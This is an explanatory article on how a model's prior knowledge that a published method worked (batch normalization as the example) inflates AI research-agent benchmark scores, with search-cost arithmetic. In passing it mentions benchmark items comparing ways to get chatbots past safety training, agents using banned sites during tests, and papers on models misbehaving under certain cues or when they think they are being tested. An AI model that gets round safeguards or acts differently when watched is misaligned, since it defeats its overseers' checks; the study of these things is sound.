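# Indirect Leakage from Knowing That a Published Machine Learning Method Works

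## How AI systems are tested on research that has already been done

Researchers often test whether an AI system can do science by giving it a problem that human scientists have already solved and comparing its answer with theirs. The system has usually learned from a great deal of scientific writing, so it may already know that a certain technique succeeded on that problem. This is *outcome knowledge*, whether or not the system also recalls the code, numbers or text that showed the success. If the test is supposed to measure the ability to find an answer, outcome knowledge can raise the score even though the system found nothing, and this effect is *indirect leakage*.

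Many of these tests use problems from machine learning. Experiments in that field run entirely in software, cost relatively little, and produce a number that a program can check.

### Training cutoffs and agents

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers train it on a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and code, which adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. After training, all of the model's knowledge of science is in those weights, and the model has no stored copy of the documents to look things up in.

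A model's *training cutoff* is the approximate date after which its training data contain little or no material. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation page for a model released on September 1, 2026, gives a cutoff of June 2026 and explains the term as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable".

The training cutoff a developer reports is only approximate. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested models on successive versions of the same documents. They found that the date a model's knowledge matched was often far from the reported cutoff, partly because new web crawls include many old pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares several cutoff estimates for each model. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date was January 2025, the model's own answer was April 2024, and the benchmark detected breaks in the model's knowledge at February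 2023 and December 2024. A paper that came out shortly before a cutoff may therefore have left little trace in the model, and the official date alone is not enough to tell whether it did.

A language model on its own only produces text. An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classes a system as a research agent if the system, rather than a human, chooses each next action.

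In machine learning research the steps form a loop. Suppose the agent starts with a network that sorts photographs into categories. It proposes a change, such as a higher learning rate (the size of the adjustment each training step makes to the weights). It edits the code, trains the altered network and measures accuracy on photographs not used in training. Then it decides whether to keep the change, drop it or try something else, and repeats these steps until the time or computing budget runs out. Training usually takes the most time and computing, so much of the skill is in choosing which changes to test.

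### Four kinds of test

The most literal test is replication. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent given a complete research paper can rebuild its experiments from scratch, without looking at the authors' code. It uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and grades each attempt against a checklist written with one of the paper's authors. The checklists contain 8,316 items in total. Outcome knowledge matters least in this kind of test because every agent has the method and the results, so the score mostly measures engineering.

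In other tests, the agent has to improve a metric. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The agent gets up to 24 hours of trial and error per competition, and its result is ranked against those of the human entrants on the original leaderboard. Any approach that improves the score counts. *MLS-Bench* (2026) is stricter, since its 140 tasks require a better method and include controls meant to rule out gains from a bigger model or from tampering with the evaluation. In May 2026, the leading agents were noticeably better at tuning existing methods than at producing new ones that passed those controls.

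In a *rediscovery task*, an agent is given the problem from a published study, but not the study's method or finding, and is scored on how well it recovers what was withheld or matches the study's result. The published study is called the *target paper*. One task in *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asks how a language model's accuracy depends on where in a long input the relevant information sits. The agent is not given the experimental design or the published conclusion that accuracy is highest when the relevant document comes first or last and lowest when it is in the middle. It must design and run an experiment, then write up what it found. A grading program splits the write-up into single claims and counts how many match the target paper's.

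In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) built three tasks of this kind from papers that a leading conference had selected for talks. They divided each paper's findings into about ten parts and disabled web access. Their group of cooperating agents recovered 62.7 percent of the parts on average.

In the last kind of test, an *outcome prediction task*, a model predicts which idea or experiment will do better without running any experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) show a model two research ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot past its safety training, and ask which scored higher. The correct answer is the idea that did better on more benchmarks in the paper that compared them. Each of their 1,585 test pairs contains at least one idea published after the base model's cutoff.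 Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing, but a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers trained on 6,000 older pairs chose correctly 77 percent of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same design to pairs drawn from public leaderboards.

### Why test makers use published work

AI systems are tested on research that has already been done mainly because the results are easier to grade. When an agent reports something new, someone has to check whether it is true, which can require repeating the experiments or, in other sciences, doing laboratory work. Wang and colleagues use established findings for this reason. The usual alternative is to have another language model judge the agent's paper, which they consider a coarse substitute. A published finding has already been peer reviewed, and the agent's result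 can be compared with the published figure or table.

Grading is laborious even when the answer is known. Starace and colleagues needed several weeks per paper to prepare their checklists, and found that an expert could take tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. Grading would be much harder without the answer. Past work also provides a human result to compare with the agent's score.

Publishing a paper makes the answer to the test available to everyone, including the companies that collect training data. Other researchers cite a successful paper, teachers explain it, programmers build its method into their software, and a model trained afterwards learns from all of that. Test makers can stop an agent from looking up the answer during the test, but this doesn't remove what the model has already learned. Du and Chung cut the internet connection. Starace and colleagues left it on but banned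 certain sites. They caught agents using those sites in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs as zero.

### Contamination and memorization

Machine learning researchers have long worried about a simpler version of this problem called *contamination*, in which earlier exposure to a test's material or answers raises a model's score without a matching improvement on new problems. The clearest case is a model that was trained on the test questions.

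*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a direct measurement of that case. A small open model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 percent across six benchmarks. When trained instead on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3 percent. Its score rose from 21.7 to 40.0 percent on the problems of a 2025 mathematics contest but did not change on another contest.

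Test material can enter training data without being copied exactly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists routes including blog posts, teaching materials, solution write-ups, and deliberate inclusion by developers. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test questions, paraphrases of them, and other questions from the same source as the test. These definitions are all based on how close the training data is to the test question. They fit a rediscovery task poorly because its answer is a finding, which can appear in thousands of documents that share no sentence with the test.

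*Memorization* is the narrower ability to reproduce specific text, code or figures from training documents. For example, Chan and colleagues found that when they gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of the *Titanic* dataset from a Kaggle competition, it could continue with several more.

This kind of copying is fairly easy to catch by comparing the output with the original. Chan and colleagues ran a plagiarism detector over the agents' programs and disqualified any that were more than 60 percent similar to a leading human entry. They concede that the reuse of "high-level strategies" is hard to detect, although their checks found no systematic inflation in GPT-4o's scores. Starace and colleagues likewise warn that later models may have "internalized solutions" to their papers. A plagiarism detector will not catch an agent that remembers only which family of methods won a competition,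 because the agent will write new code.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization, introduced in 2015, is the example throughout. It is so familiar that any current model's training data can be expected to cover it, which makes the effect of knowing the outcome easy to see.

A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit produces a number, its *activation*, for every example that passes through. Training feeds in the examples in small groups called mini-batches and adjusts the weights after each group. Every adjustment to the early layers changes the numbers that arrive at the later ones. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added a step that puts these numbers back on a common scale. For each activation $x$, the network computes the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ over the current mini-batch, and then

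$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x}+\beta .$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with its other weights, so it can undo the normalization wherever that helps. Suppose a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the four photographs in a mini-batch. The mean and variance are both 5, and the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A unit that produced 200, 400, 600 and 800 would have the same four normalized values.

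Ioffe and Szegedy tried batch normalization on Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The original network needed 31.0 million training steps to reach its best accuracy, 72.2 percent. With batch normalization and no other change, it reached the same accuracy in 13.3 million steps. With a learning rate five times higher and several further adjustments, it needed 2.1 million, which the paper gives as 14 times fewer steps than the original. The same increase in learning rate had made the original network's weights grow to infinity. Much of the speed-up therefore came from settings that normalization made usable but that researchers still had to find.

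Ioffe and Szegedy argued that a layer learns slowly when the distribution of its inputs keeps changing, a problem they named internal covariate shift, and that batch normalization helps by holding the distribution steady. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after the normalization step, with a mean and variance that kept changing. The noise made the inputs to later layers fluctuate more than in a network with no normalization. If steady inputs were the cause of the benefit, the noise should have removed it, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized network without noise and far better than the one with no normalization.

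Santurkar and colleagues proposed that normalization makes the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) change more smoothly as the weights change, so large steps are less risky. In their experiments, several other ways of normalizing gave similar benefits. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers another explanation, that the method helps by letting training handle the length and direction of a layer's weight vector separately.

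No one in this dispute doubted that the method worked. Santurkar and colleagues call its practical success "indisputable", and note that it had more than 6,000 citations and had become a default part of most deep learning models. Engineers had used it for three years with an explanation that was probably wrong, because knowing that it worked was enough for them to decide to put it in their networks.

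In a rediscovery task based on the 2015 batch normalization paper, an agent might receive the original Inception network and the photographs, without the paper or internet access, and have to reach 72.2 percent accuracy in as few training steps as possible. If it adds batch normalization on its first attempt, then raises the learning rate and matches the published speed-up a few experiments later, it has shown that it can write the code and tune the training. In 2015 the same run would also have been a discovery, but if the model already knew that batch normalization worked, it is unclear what its success shows about its ability to discover.

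## Knowing that a method works without remembering the paper

Models can retain different amounts of a published result. One model might reproduce the paper's code, while another has learned only that people normalize activations in networks of this kind. Both would probably add batch normalization within their first few attempts at the task described above.

### Levels of knowledge

The table lists six things a model might know about batch normalization, and what each of them leaves a searcher to do.

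| What the model knows | In the case of batch normalization | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| The code | A working program for Inception with the normalization step in place | Run it |
| The reported numbers | 72.2 percent accuracy after 2.1 million steps instead of 31.0 million | Find the method, but with a target to aim at |
| The recipe | Normalize each activation over the mini-batch, rescale it with learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$, raise the learning rate fivefold | Write and debug the code |
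| The direction | Normalizing activations inside the network makes it train faster | Work out what to average over, what the network should learn and which settings to change |
| The existence of a solution | Some change to the network cut the training steps more than tenfold | Find the change |
| The worth of the problem | Slow training was a problem on which large gains were possible | Choose an approach with no sign of which one works |

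Outcome knowledge is knowing that a particular technique succeeded on a particular problem. The direction is the least a model can know that meets this definition. Code or a recipe counts only if the model also knows that it worked, which it usually will, since people seldom copy and explain methods that failed. Knowing that a solution exists or that the problem is worth solving doesn't count, because neither identifies a technique. Both still help, and a rediscovery task usually gives them to every agent. An agent told to reach 72.2 percent in as few steps as possible can guess that somebody has done it in far fewer than 31.0 million. Ioffe and Szegedy didn't have that assurance in 2015, so even an agent without outcome knowledge starts with an advantage over them.

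A researcher who knows which direction works can skip the alternatives. Someone who wanted faster training in 2015 could also have tried different starting weights or a different rule for adjusting them, and testing each idea would have taken training runs. If the first version with normalization trains badly, a researcher who knows that the idea works will look for a bug instead of dropping it, as someone unsure might. A researcher who remembers the full reported speed-up also knows to keep adjusting the settings after seeing the gain from normalization alone, where others might reasonably have stopped.

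An experiment on newer papers gives some idea of how much of an answer the direction contains. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) had one model, the generator, try to arrive at the idea of a paper it had not seen. The generator asks multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper and then picks the answer. If the generator gave that answer probability $p$, the choice adds $-\log_2 p$ bits to a total, $K$. An answer given an even chance adds 1 bit, and one given a chance of 1 in 1,000 adds about 10. $K$ measures how much the generator needed to be told. Wen, Ma and Liang prove that if the same generator picked its own answers at random according to its stated probabilities, it would reach the idea with a probability of at least the average of $2^{-K}$.

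A third model judged the generator's proposals against two criteria. To meet the first, a proposal had to match the paper's research direction and type of contribution. To meet the second, it also had to contain the paper's central object and the mechanism that defines it. On the 74 papers where Claude Opus 5 met both, it had used an average of 56.8 bits of information when it met the first and a total of 72.2 when it met the second. Nearly four fifths of the information was used to find the direction, and more than half of that, 33.3 bits, came from questions about missing keywords.

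If batch normalization is at all similar, a model that remembers little more than the word "normalization" already has most of the information it needs to guess the method. The comparison is loose, because the directions in this experiment were more specific than the one in the table, and because the number of bits reflects how hard an idea is to guess rather than how hard it is to establish that it works.

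### Memorization, soft contamination and general principles

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses *leakage* as the broad term for anything that lets a model "cheat" with information it should not have. Contamination and memorization are narrower terms. Indirect leakage fits the broad definition, but it doesn't require the model to reproduce anything.

Indirect leakage is much harder to correct for than copied test answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some publicly released base models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were absent from their input. Giving those examples zero credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. A scorer can do this because the copied text identifies the affected items, but when an agent writes its own implementation of batch normalization, there is no copied text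 to show whether it already knew the method works.

Training data can also contain the substance of a test item in different wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this *soft contamination* in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. For example, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this by a different method.

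They looked for such duplicates in Olmo 3's published training data, searching 1 percent of the pretraining text and all of the data from later training stages. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems they took from the contest site Codeforces. The best of the filters that developers use to clean their data removed only 6.5 percent of these duplicates.

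Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent on both the half they had rewritten and the other half. It did not rise on a separate test of detective stories, but the model scored close to chance on that test, which might have hidden a real gain. Training on rewritten logic puzzles gave almost no benefit. When the researchers mixed in duplicates at roughly the rate they had found in real training data, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions was still 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training.

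Outcome knowledge can get into a model through soft contamination. A tutorial that explains why deep networks train slowly and then introduces batch normalization is, in effect, a duplicate of the rediscovery task. But outcome knowledge can also come from text that is far from equivalent to the task, such as a program for sorting X-ray images that normalizes the output of every layer. Even a perfect filter for semantic duplicates would leave that program in the training data.

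General principles are harder to separate from outcome knowledge. Researchers knew well before 2015 that a network trains faster if its input data have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and doing the same inside the network is a fairly short step from there. A model that took this step on its own would show the ability that test makers want to measure. One workable criterion is how confident the model would have been if nobody had ever reported, or relied on, a result from trying this technique on this problem. That much of its confidence comes from general principles, and the rest comes from outcome knowledge. A model without such exposure usually doesn't exist, so applying the criterion requires an estimate.

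Under this criterion, whether a fact counts as outcome knowledge also depends on the problem. The fact that normalization helps inside a network is outcome knowledge in a task built from the 2015 paper, but ordinary background for an engineer designing a network for a new kind of data in 2026.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model's training data contained neither the 2015 batch normalization paper nor any explanation of it, only thousands of later papers and programs that use the method by default. None of them compares networks with and without it. The model would still have outcome knowledge, because people adopted the method after it had succeeded, and the model would rate it highly as a result. It could learn from their usage that the method is worth including, but unlike a reader of the paper, it probably wouldn't learn how much the method helps, or that much of the original gain came from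 a higher learning rate.

Suppose the model has read about batch normalization in image classifiers, and the task concerns speech. Trying the method there doesn't count as using outcome knowledge about speech, because it relies on an inference from a related problem, as human researchers do all the time. Such an inference can fail. If memory limits force the engineer to train on one example at a time, then for a unit that produces a single number per example, the mean $\mu$ equals that number and $\hat{x}$ is always zero, so the unit passes on the same value for every input. The amount of inference required depends on how different the problems are. If the new task uses the same network with a slightly different set of photographs, it requires hardly any, and the two problems are effectively the same.

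Ideas also circulate before publication in talks, drafts and forum threads, and a model whose cutoff precedes a paper may have learned from one of these. It has outcome knowledge if the discussion included a result, such as a remark that somebody tried normalizing the activations and training went several times faster. If somebody only suggested trying it, the remark supplies a hypothesis, and perhaps a little confidence if the person who made it has a good record.

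### Why common checks miss it

Most contamination checks look for memorized text. *DevOps-Gym* (2026), a benchmark of software development and operations tasks, uses a typical check. It took 20 snippets from each candidate code repository, gave a model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each, and compared the model's next 50 tokens with the original. It flagged a snippet if any of five similarity measures was too high, and set a limit of 20 percent flagged snippets per repository. Even in the cleanest repositories, 10 percent of snippets were flagged, because programmers write common operations in much the same way. A model that knew batch normalization only as a habit could pass this check on the original authors' code and still know to use the method.

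Checks on web use have a similar limit, because they cannot detect knowledge already in the model's weights. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three grades of leaked material that an agent may come across while searching: links that reveal the benchmark's name or question identifiers, pages with the context a question came from, and pages with the answer itself. All three leave a trace in the agent's log. Ding and colleagues expect contamination to affect benchmarks of reproduction and discovery most, since the targets of these benchmarks are published papers.

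Test makers can also remove the results from whatever the model reads. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* does this, and argues that leakage is unlikely to explain its models' accuracy because they would have to reconstruct how two ideas compared on a particular leaderboard, which takes more than looking up a single paper. This is a good argument against memorized rankings but a weaker one against outcome knowledge, since a model that knows one of the two methods became standard can often pick the winner without any ranking. Better evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model with broad training, struggled on the same comparisons without extra training for them. It should have done well if a general sense of what had succeeded were enough.

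Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that nobody can refute claims of machine reasoning while training data stay closed. Whether an output is evidence of reasoning or of retrieval depends on whether someone can point to a near-duplicate in the data, which can be hard to find even with access because the idea may appear in another formulation or language. Mossel therefore wants developers to publish their training data in searchable form. This would help with obscure or recent methods, where an empty search would be some evidence that the model had not retrieved the idea. A search for batch normalization would return thousands of documents without showing how much the model had relied on them.

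*AIRA_2* (2026), which presents an agent for machine learning research, warns that extra search steps on public Kaggle competitions could simply raise the chance that the model recalls a known solution. A score that climbs steadily over a long run therefore does not show whether the agent is learning from its experiments. The paper also mentions a more pragmatic view, which is to let agents use winning solutions and ask them to improve on them.

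### What the MLE-bench tests found

In 2024 Chan and colleagues ran two tests of whether MLE-bench scores depended on what a model had already learned about the competitions. The first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it saw in training, so they calculated the average probability the model gave to each token, given the text before it, in the main competition page and the five most popular discussion posts, where winners typically explain their approach. They found no correlation between familiarity with a competition and performance on it.

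The second test used descriptions of all 75 competitions that had been rewritten by hand to remove the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent did not strictly need. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5 percent of attempts with the original descriptions (standard error 0.6 points) and 8.4 percent with the rewritten ones (standard error 1.0 points).

These results are evidence that GPT-4o did not gain much from recognizing competitions by their wording and retrieving stored solutions. The two percentages are nearly equal, but the estimates are imprecise. If the two errors are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −2.2 to +2.4 points, so the disguise could still have reduced GPT-4o's medals by a quarter.

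The disguise also had to leave the problem itself intact. An agent that knows which kind of model tends to win on a certain kind of data can therefore use that knowledge on both versions, and the comparison will show no difference even if the knowledge helped a lot. The familiarity test has a related weakness because it measures only how predictable a model finds the wording of six pages. The model could have learned the winning approach from other documents, or it could find a page predictable because the prose is ordinary.

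GPT-4o was also a weak agent by later standards. It produced a valid submission in only 55 percent of attempts, and knowing the right approach doesn't help an agent much if it can't carry it out. A stronger agent might benefit more from the same knowledge, and Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models.

Comparing two agents that run on the same model doesn't cancel the effect either. *AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) compares two such agents on 16 Kaggle competitions. It notes that the shared model may have seen anything from task descriptions to recipes for useful input features to full solution code, and that one agent may exploit this more than the other. It does not measure how much this mattered.

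### Four safety papers with most of their claims hidden

A 2026 experiment on research planning shows how easily a probe for prior knowledge can go wrong. The researchers took four recent AI safety papers, hid every claim except the main finding, and asked seven models to propose the missing experiments. Each model could make up to 64 proposals and tried four times. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the proposals and accepted one only if it varied the same thing as a hidden experiment and measured something comparable, whether or not the predicted result was right.

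| Paper | Hidden claims | Found by at least one model in 64 proposals | Most author surnames any model could name |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 8 | 8 | 1 of 5 |
| *Prefill Awareness* | 12 | 10 | 1 of 5 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 9 | 7 | 0 of 6 |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | 7 | 2 | 4 of 5 |

Recovery varied more between papers than between models. On *Prefill Awareness*, GPT-5.5 found 8.8 of the 12 hidden claims on average and Claude Fable 5 found 6.0, but on *Conditional Misalignment* no model averaged more than 2 of 7. That paper shows that a model trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples may misbehave only when a prompt contains certain cues. Its five unrecovered claims all concern inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behavior so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. Even after the researchers revealed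 one of these claims, no model reached the two deepest remaining claims in 35 runs. Many proposals that matched no hidden claim were still sensible experiments, so a low score may only mean that the paper took a less obvious route.

To rule out memorization, the researchers had shown each model the masked paper and asked whether it recognized the paper or could recall the missing experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes for *Alignment Pretraining*, so the researchers set aside those two models' results on that paper. A critic who was building a similar test pointed out that real recall was very unlikely, because *Alignment Pretraining* came out in December 2025, two months after the release of Haiku 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6 has a training cutoff of May 2025. The researchers agreed and suggested that the two models, being weaker, had hallucinated the memory.

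In another probe, they gave each model a paper's title and asked for the authors' surnames. No model could name any author of *Alignment Pretraining*. Three models named four of the five authors of *Conditional Misalignment*, but those four had also written a well-known February 2025 paper on a closely related subject, which was in the models' training data. For the other two papers, the only names the models got right were Li and Wang. The correct answers reflected common surnames and knowledge of who works on what. The models were best at naming authors for *Conditional Misalignment*, the paper whose experiments they were worst at proposing.

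Both sides concluded that memorization did not explain the results. The critic was more worried about the small number of papers and about whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability. The critic also proposed a better probe, which would give the model the title and author list and ask it to recall as many details of the paper as possible. A model whose cutoff definitely precedes the paper would answer the same question, to show how many details a model can guess. Some evidence suggests this would work. When the critic asked about a paper on how models behave when they think someone is testing them, Fable 5 recalled a specific habit of the model studied there, whereas the answers about *Alignment Pretraining* read like guesses.

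Wen, Ma and Liang used a similar screen before their experiment, excluding any paper that one of their generators could recall from its title alone. Recall of details is closer to what matters than recall of names, but this screen still starts with the paper's title. A model that knows batch normalization as a habit may not connect it with any title or author. The title can also reveal the answer. The full 2015 title, *Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift*, names the technique, the problem and the success, so any competent model could produce plausible details from it. The comparison with an older model is therefore important, and for a method from 2015 someone would have to train that older model specially.

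## How knowing the outcome shortens a search

A simple model of research as search shows how much work knowing the outcome can save. Suppose there are 32 candidate changes for speeding up the training of the Inception network, and only batch normalization works. Testing a change takes one GPU-hour (an hour on one of the graphics chips used to train neural networks), and the result is always correct. An agent that doesn't know which change works tests them one at a time until one does. Real Inception runs took much longer than an hour, but the comparisons below depend mostly on the number of tests.

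The working change is equally likely to be anywhere in the agent's list, so with $N$ candidates the expected number of tests is

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+N}{N}=\frac{N+1}{2}.$$

With 32 candidates, the expected search time is 16.5 GPU-hours. If the agent knows that the answer is one of four changes, perhaps because it remembers that the solution involved normalization, the expected time falls to 2.5 GPU-hours. If it already knows the answer, it needs one GPU-hour to confirm it.

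Each bit of information halves the number of candidates:

| Bits of information | Candidates left | Expected GPU-hours | Hours saved by the latest bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 16.5 | |
| 1 | 16 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first bits of information save the most search time. An agent that knows only which group of four candidates contains the answer saves 14 of the 15.5 hours that knowing the exact answer would save. Indirect leakage can therefore shorten a search substantially even when a model remembers nothing specific.

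No other three-bit hint would do better on average. *Distributed Storage for Data Security* (2014) proves that a hint with $Z$ possible values cannot reduce the expected number of guesses below the average of $\lceil G/Z \rceil$, where $G$ is the number of guesses the best search takes without a hint. A three-bit hint has eight possible values, so with 32 equally likely candidates the limit is exactly 2.5 guesses.

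The agent without the three-bit hint needs 6.6 times as much compute as the agent with it to do the same job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research skill with a similar ratio, the *compute multiplier*, which is the experimental compute an expert needs to reach a score divided by the compute the model needs. On a task with leakage, a model could therefore get a multiplier of 6.6 against an equally skilled expert.

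### Uneven probabilities

An agent seldom has a clean list of four. It is more likely to find some candidates more plausible than others, and the probabilities it gives them before running any experiment are its *prior*. The best order is then the obvious one. *Guesswork with Quantum Side Information* (2020) credits Massey with the proof that guessing in decreasing order of probability minimizes the expected number of guesses. If $p_1$ is the largest probability, $p_2$ the next and so on, the expected cost is

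$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} k\,p_k .$$

Suppose an agent gives batch normalization a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 31 changes. If these probabilities are accurate, its expected search time is $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 17=2.6$ hours. That is almost the same as with the list of four, even though the agent isn't certain which change is right.

Language models also generate proposals, and may repeat them, rather than working down a list. If each proposal independently has probability $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $K$ proposals is right is $1-(1-p)^K$. For 16 proposals, this chance is 40 percent when $p=1/32$ and 99 percent when $p=1/4$.

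*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), which describes a way of training models on problems they rarely solve, extends this formula to a mixture of attempts with and without guidance. If $K$ attempts have no guidance and $K_g$ guided attempts each succeed with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}.$$

In the example, if only 8 of the 16 proposals use the hint, the agent still succeeds 92 percent of the time. So a model can benefit from knowing the outcome without using that knowledge consistently. Even a poor hint improves the odds whenever $s$ is greater than $p$.

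### Several choices in a row

Most methods require more than one correct choice. For batch normalization, somebody had to decide to normalize activations, choose what to average over, and then find settings that took advantage of the normalization. Suppose there are three such choices with eight options each, and only one combination is right.

If an experiment shows an improvement only when all three choices are right, the agent has to search $8^3=512$ combinations, which takes 256.5 hours on average. An agent that already knows the first choice has 64 combinations left, which take 32.5 hours on average, or 224 hours less.

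If the agent can instead check each choice before making the next, it needs an average of 4.5 tests per choice, or 13.5 hours for all three. An agent that already knows the first choice needs one hour to confirm it and an average of nine for the other two. The total is 10 hours, which saves only 3.5. With $m$ options at each of $k$ choices, the expected number of tests is $(m^k+1)/2$ when feedback comes only at the end and $k(m+1)/2$ when it comes after every choice.

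The same piece of knowledge shortens the search by 87 percent in the first case and 26 percent in the second. Leakage should therefore help most on problems where feedback is sparse. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback, so partial knowledge should help less there than on problems where an agent can't tell whether it is getting closer.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for training language models to reason. It considers a tree of reasoning steps $H$ layers deep, in which correct paths are rare. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a standard training method needs at least about $2^H/H$ samples if it rewards only a correct final answer, but at most about $H$ if it also rewards the correct steps before the first mistake.

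They also gave a model correct starts on 30 competition problems. They cut each of its failed solutions off just before the first error and had the model continue from there 32 times. For 8 of the 30 problems, the model had failed all 32 original attempts but succeeded at least once from a partial solution. Some of that gain could have come from the extra attempts, since the model got 32 more for every partial solution. Still, the result is consistent with a model that could finish these problems but rarely got through the opening steps without going wrong later.

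*Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (Fu, 2026) tests hints more directly. Fu trained a small model on math problems with pictures by rewarding correct answers, but only 3.6 percent of its attempts were correct. The training method learns by comparing four attempts at the same problem, and at the start 85 to 97 percent of these groups contained no correct attempt, so there was nothing to learn from. Giving the untrained model half of a reference solution to start from raised its accuracy from 7.2 to 34.4 percent.

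Fu then trained versions of the model with partial solutions as hints in some of the attempts, gradually phasing them out. On held-out problems, these versions scored 10.4 to 11.4 points higher than one trained without hints. The hints gave no significant benefit in an earlier experiment with easier problems, where the share of groups with no correct attempt fell from about 77 percent to 30 percent during training. Fu used only one random seed, but scores from repeated runs of the basic method had a standard deviation of less than three points, so a gain of ten is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison between hard and easy problems is weaker evidence because it comes from two separate experiments. Both papers also concern learning from many attempts at math problems, so they support the general pattern but don't show how large the effect is for research agents.

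Batch normalization is between the two extremes. Normalization alone more than halved the training steps, so a researcher could see that it was a good choice. The higher learning rate failed completely on the original network, so an agent that tested it there first might have ruled it out. An agent that knew the recipe would have tested it with normalization.

### Knowing that a solution exists

So far, we have assumed in the search model that one of the 32 changes works. Agents in a rediscovery task usually have this assurance, but the original researchers did not.

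Suppose a researcher in 2015 thinks there is a probability $\pi$ that one of the $N$ changes works, and considers them all equally likely. After $k$ failures, the chance that the next test succeeds is

$$\frac{\pi/N}{1-\pi k/N}.$$

With 32 candidates, 16 failures and $\pi=0.2$, the chance that the next candidate works is 0.69 percent. For an agent that is certain a solution exists, $\pi=1$ and the chance is 6.25 percent, nine times as high. The agent can conclude from the failures that the answer is among the remaining 16 candidates. For the researcher, who doesn't know whether a solution exists, the failures also lower the chance that any of the changes works, from 20 to 11 percent.

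Whether the researcher should stop depends on what success is worth and how promising the remaining candidates are. People usually test their best ideas first. Suppose the first 16 changes each had a 1 percent chance of working and the last 16 each had a 0.25 percent chance, which still adds up to 20 percent, and that success is worth 120 GPU-hours. The first 16 tests are worth running, because they take 14.8 GPU-hours on average, given that the search ends early if one succeeds, and a 16 percent chance of success is worth 19.2. Once all 16 have failed, each further test has only a 0.30 percent chance of succeeding. That chance is worth about 0.36 GPU-hours and the test takes one, so the researcher should stop.

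An agent with the same relative preferences that is sure a solution exists would still have a 6.25 percent chance of success per test, worth 7.5 hours. It should keep going, and it will find the answer if it does. Both agents reasoned equally well from what they knew, though an observer might credit the one that continued with greater determination or better judgment.

Knowing that a solution exists doesn't help an agent choose which change to test next, so it saves no tests if the agent would have tested all 32 anyway. Knowing the outcome also changes the order in which the agent tests them.

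### Reading noisy results

Real experiments can mislead. Training runs start from random weights and see the examples in random order, so a useless change can look good by luck and a useful one can disappoint. Suppose a test comes out positive 80 percent of the time for a method that works and 10 percent of the time for one that doesn't. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a method works after a positive result. If the prior probability is $p$, it is

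$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p+0.1\,(1-p)}.$$

An agent that considers all 32 candidates equally likely starts at $p=1/32$. A positive result raises this to about 21 percent, so the agent still thinks the result was probably a false alarm. The same result takes an agent that starts at $p=0.9$ to about 99 percent, and that agent can move on to tuning the method.

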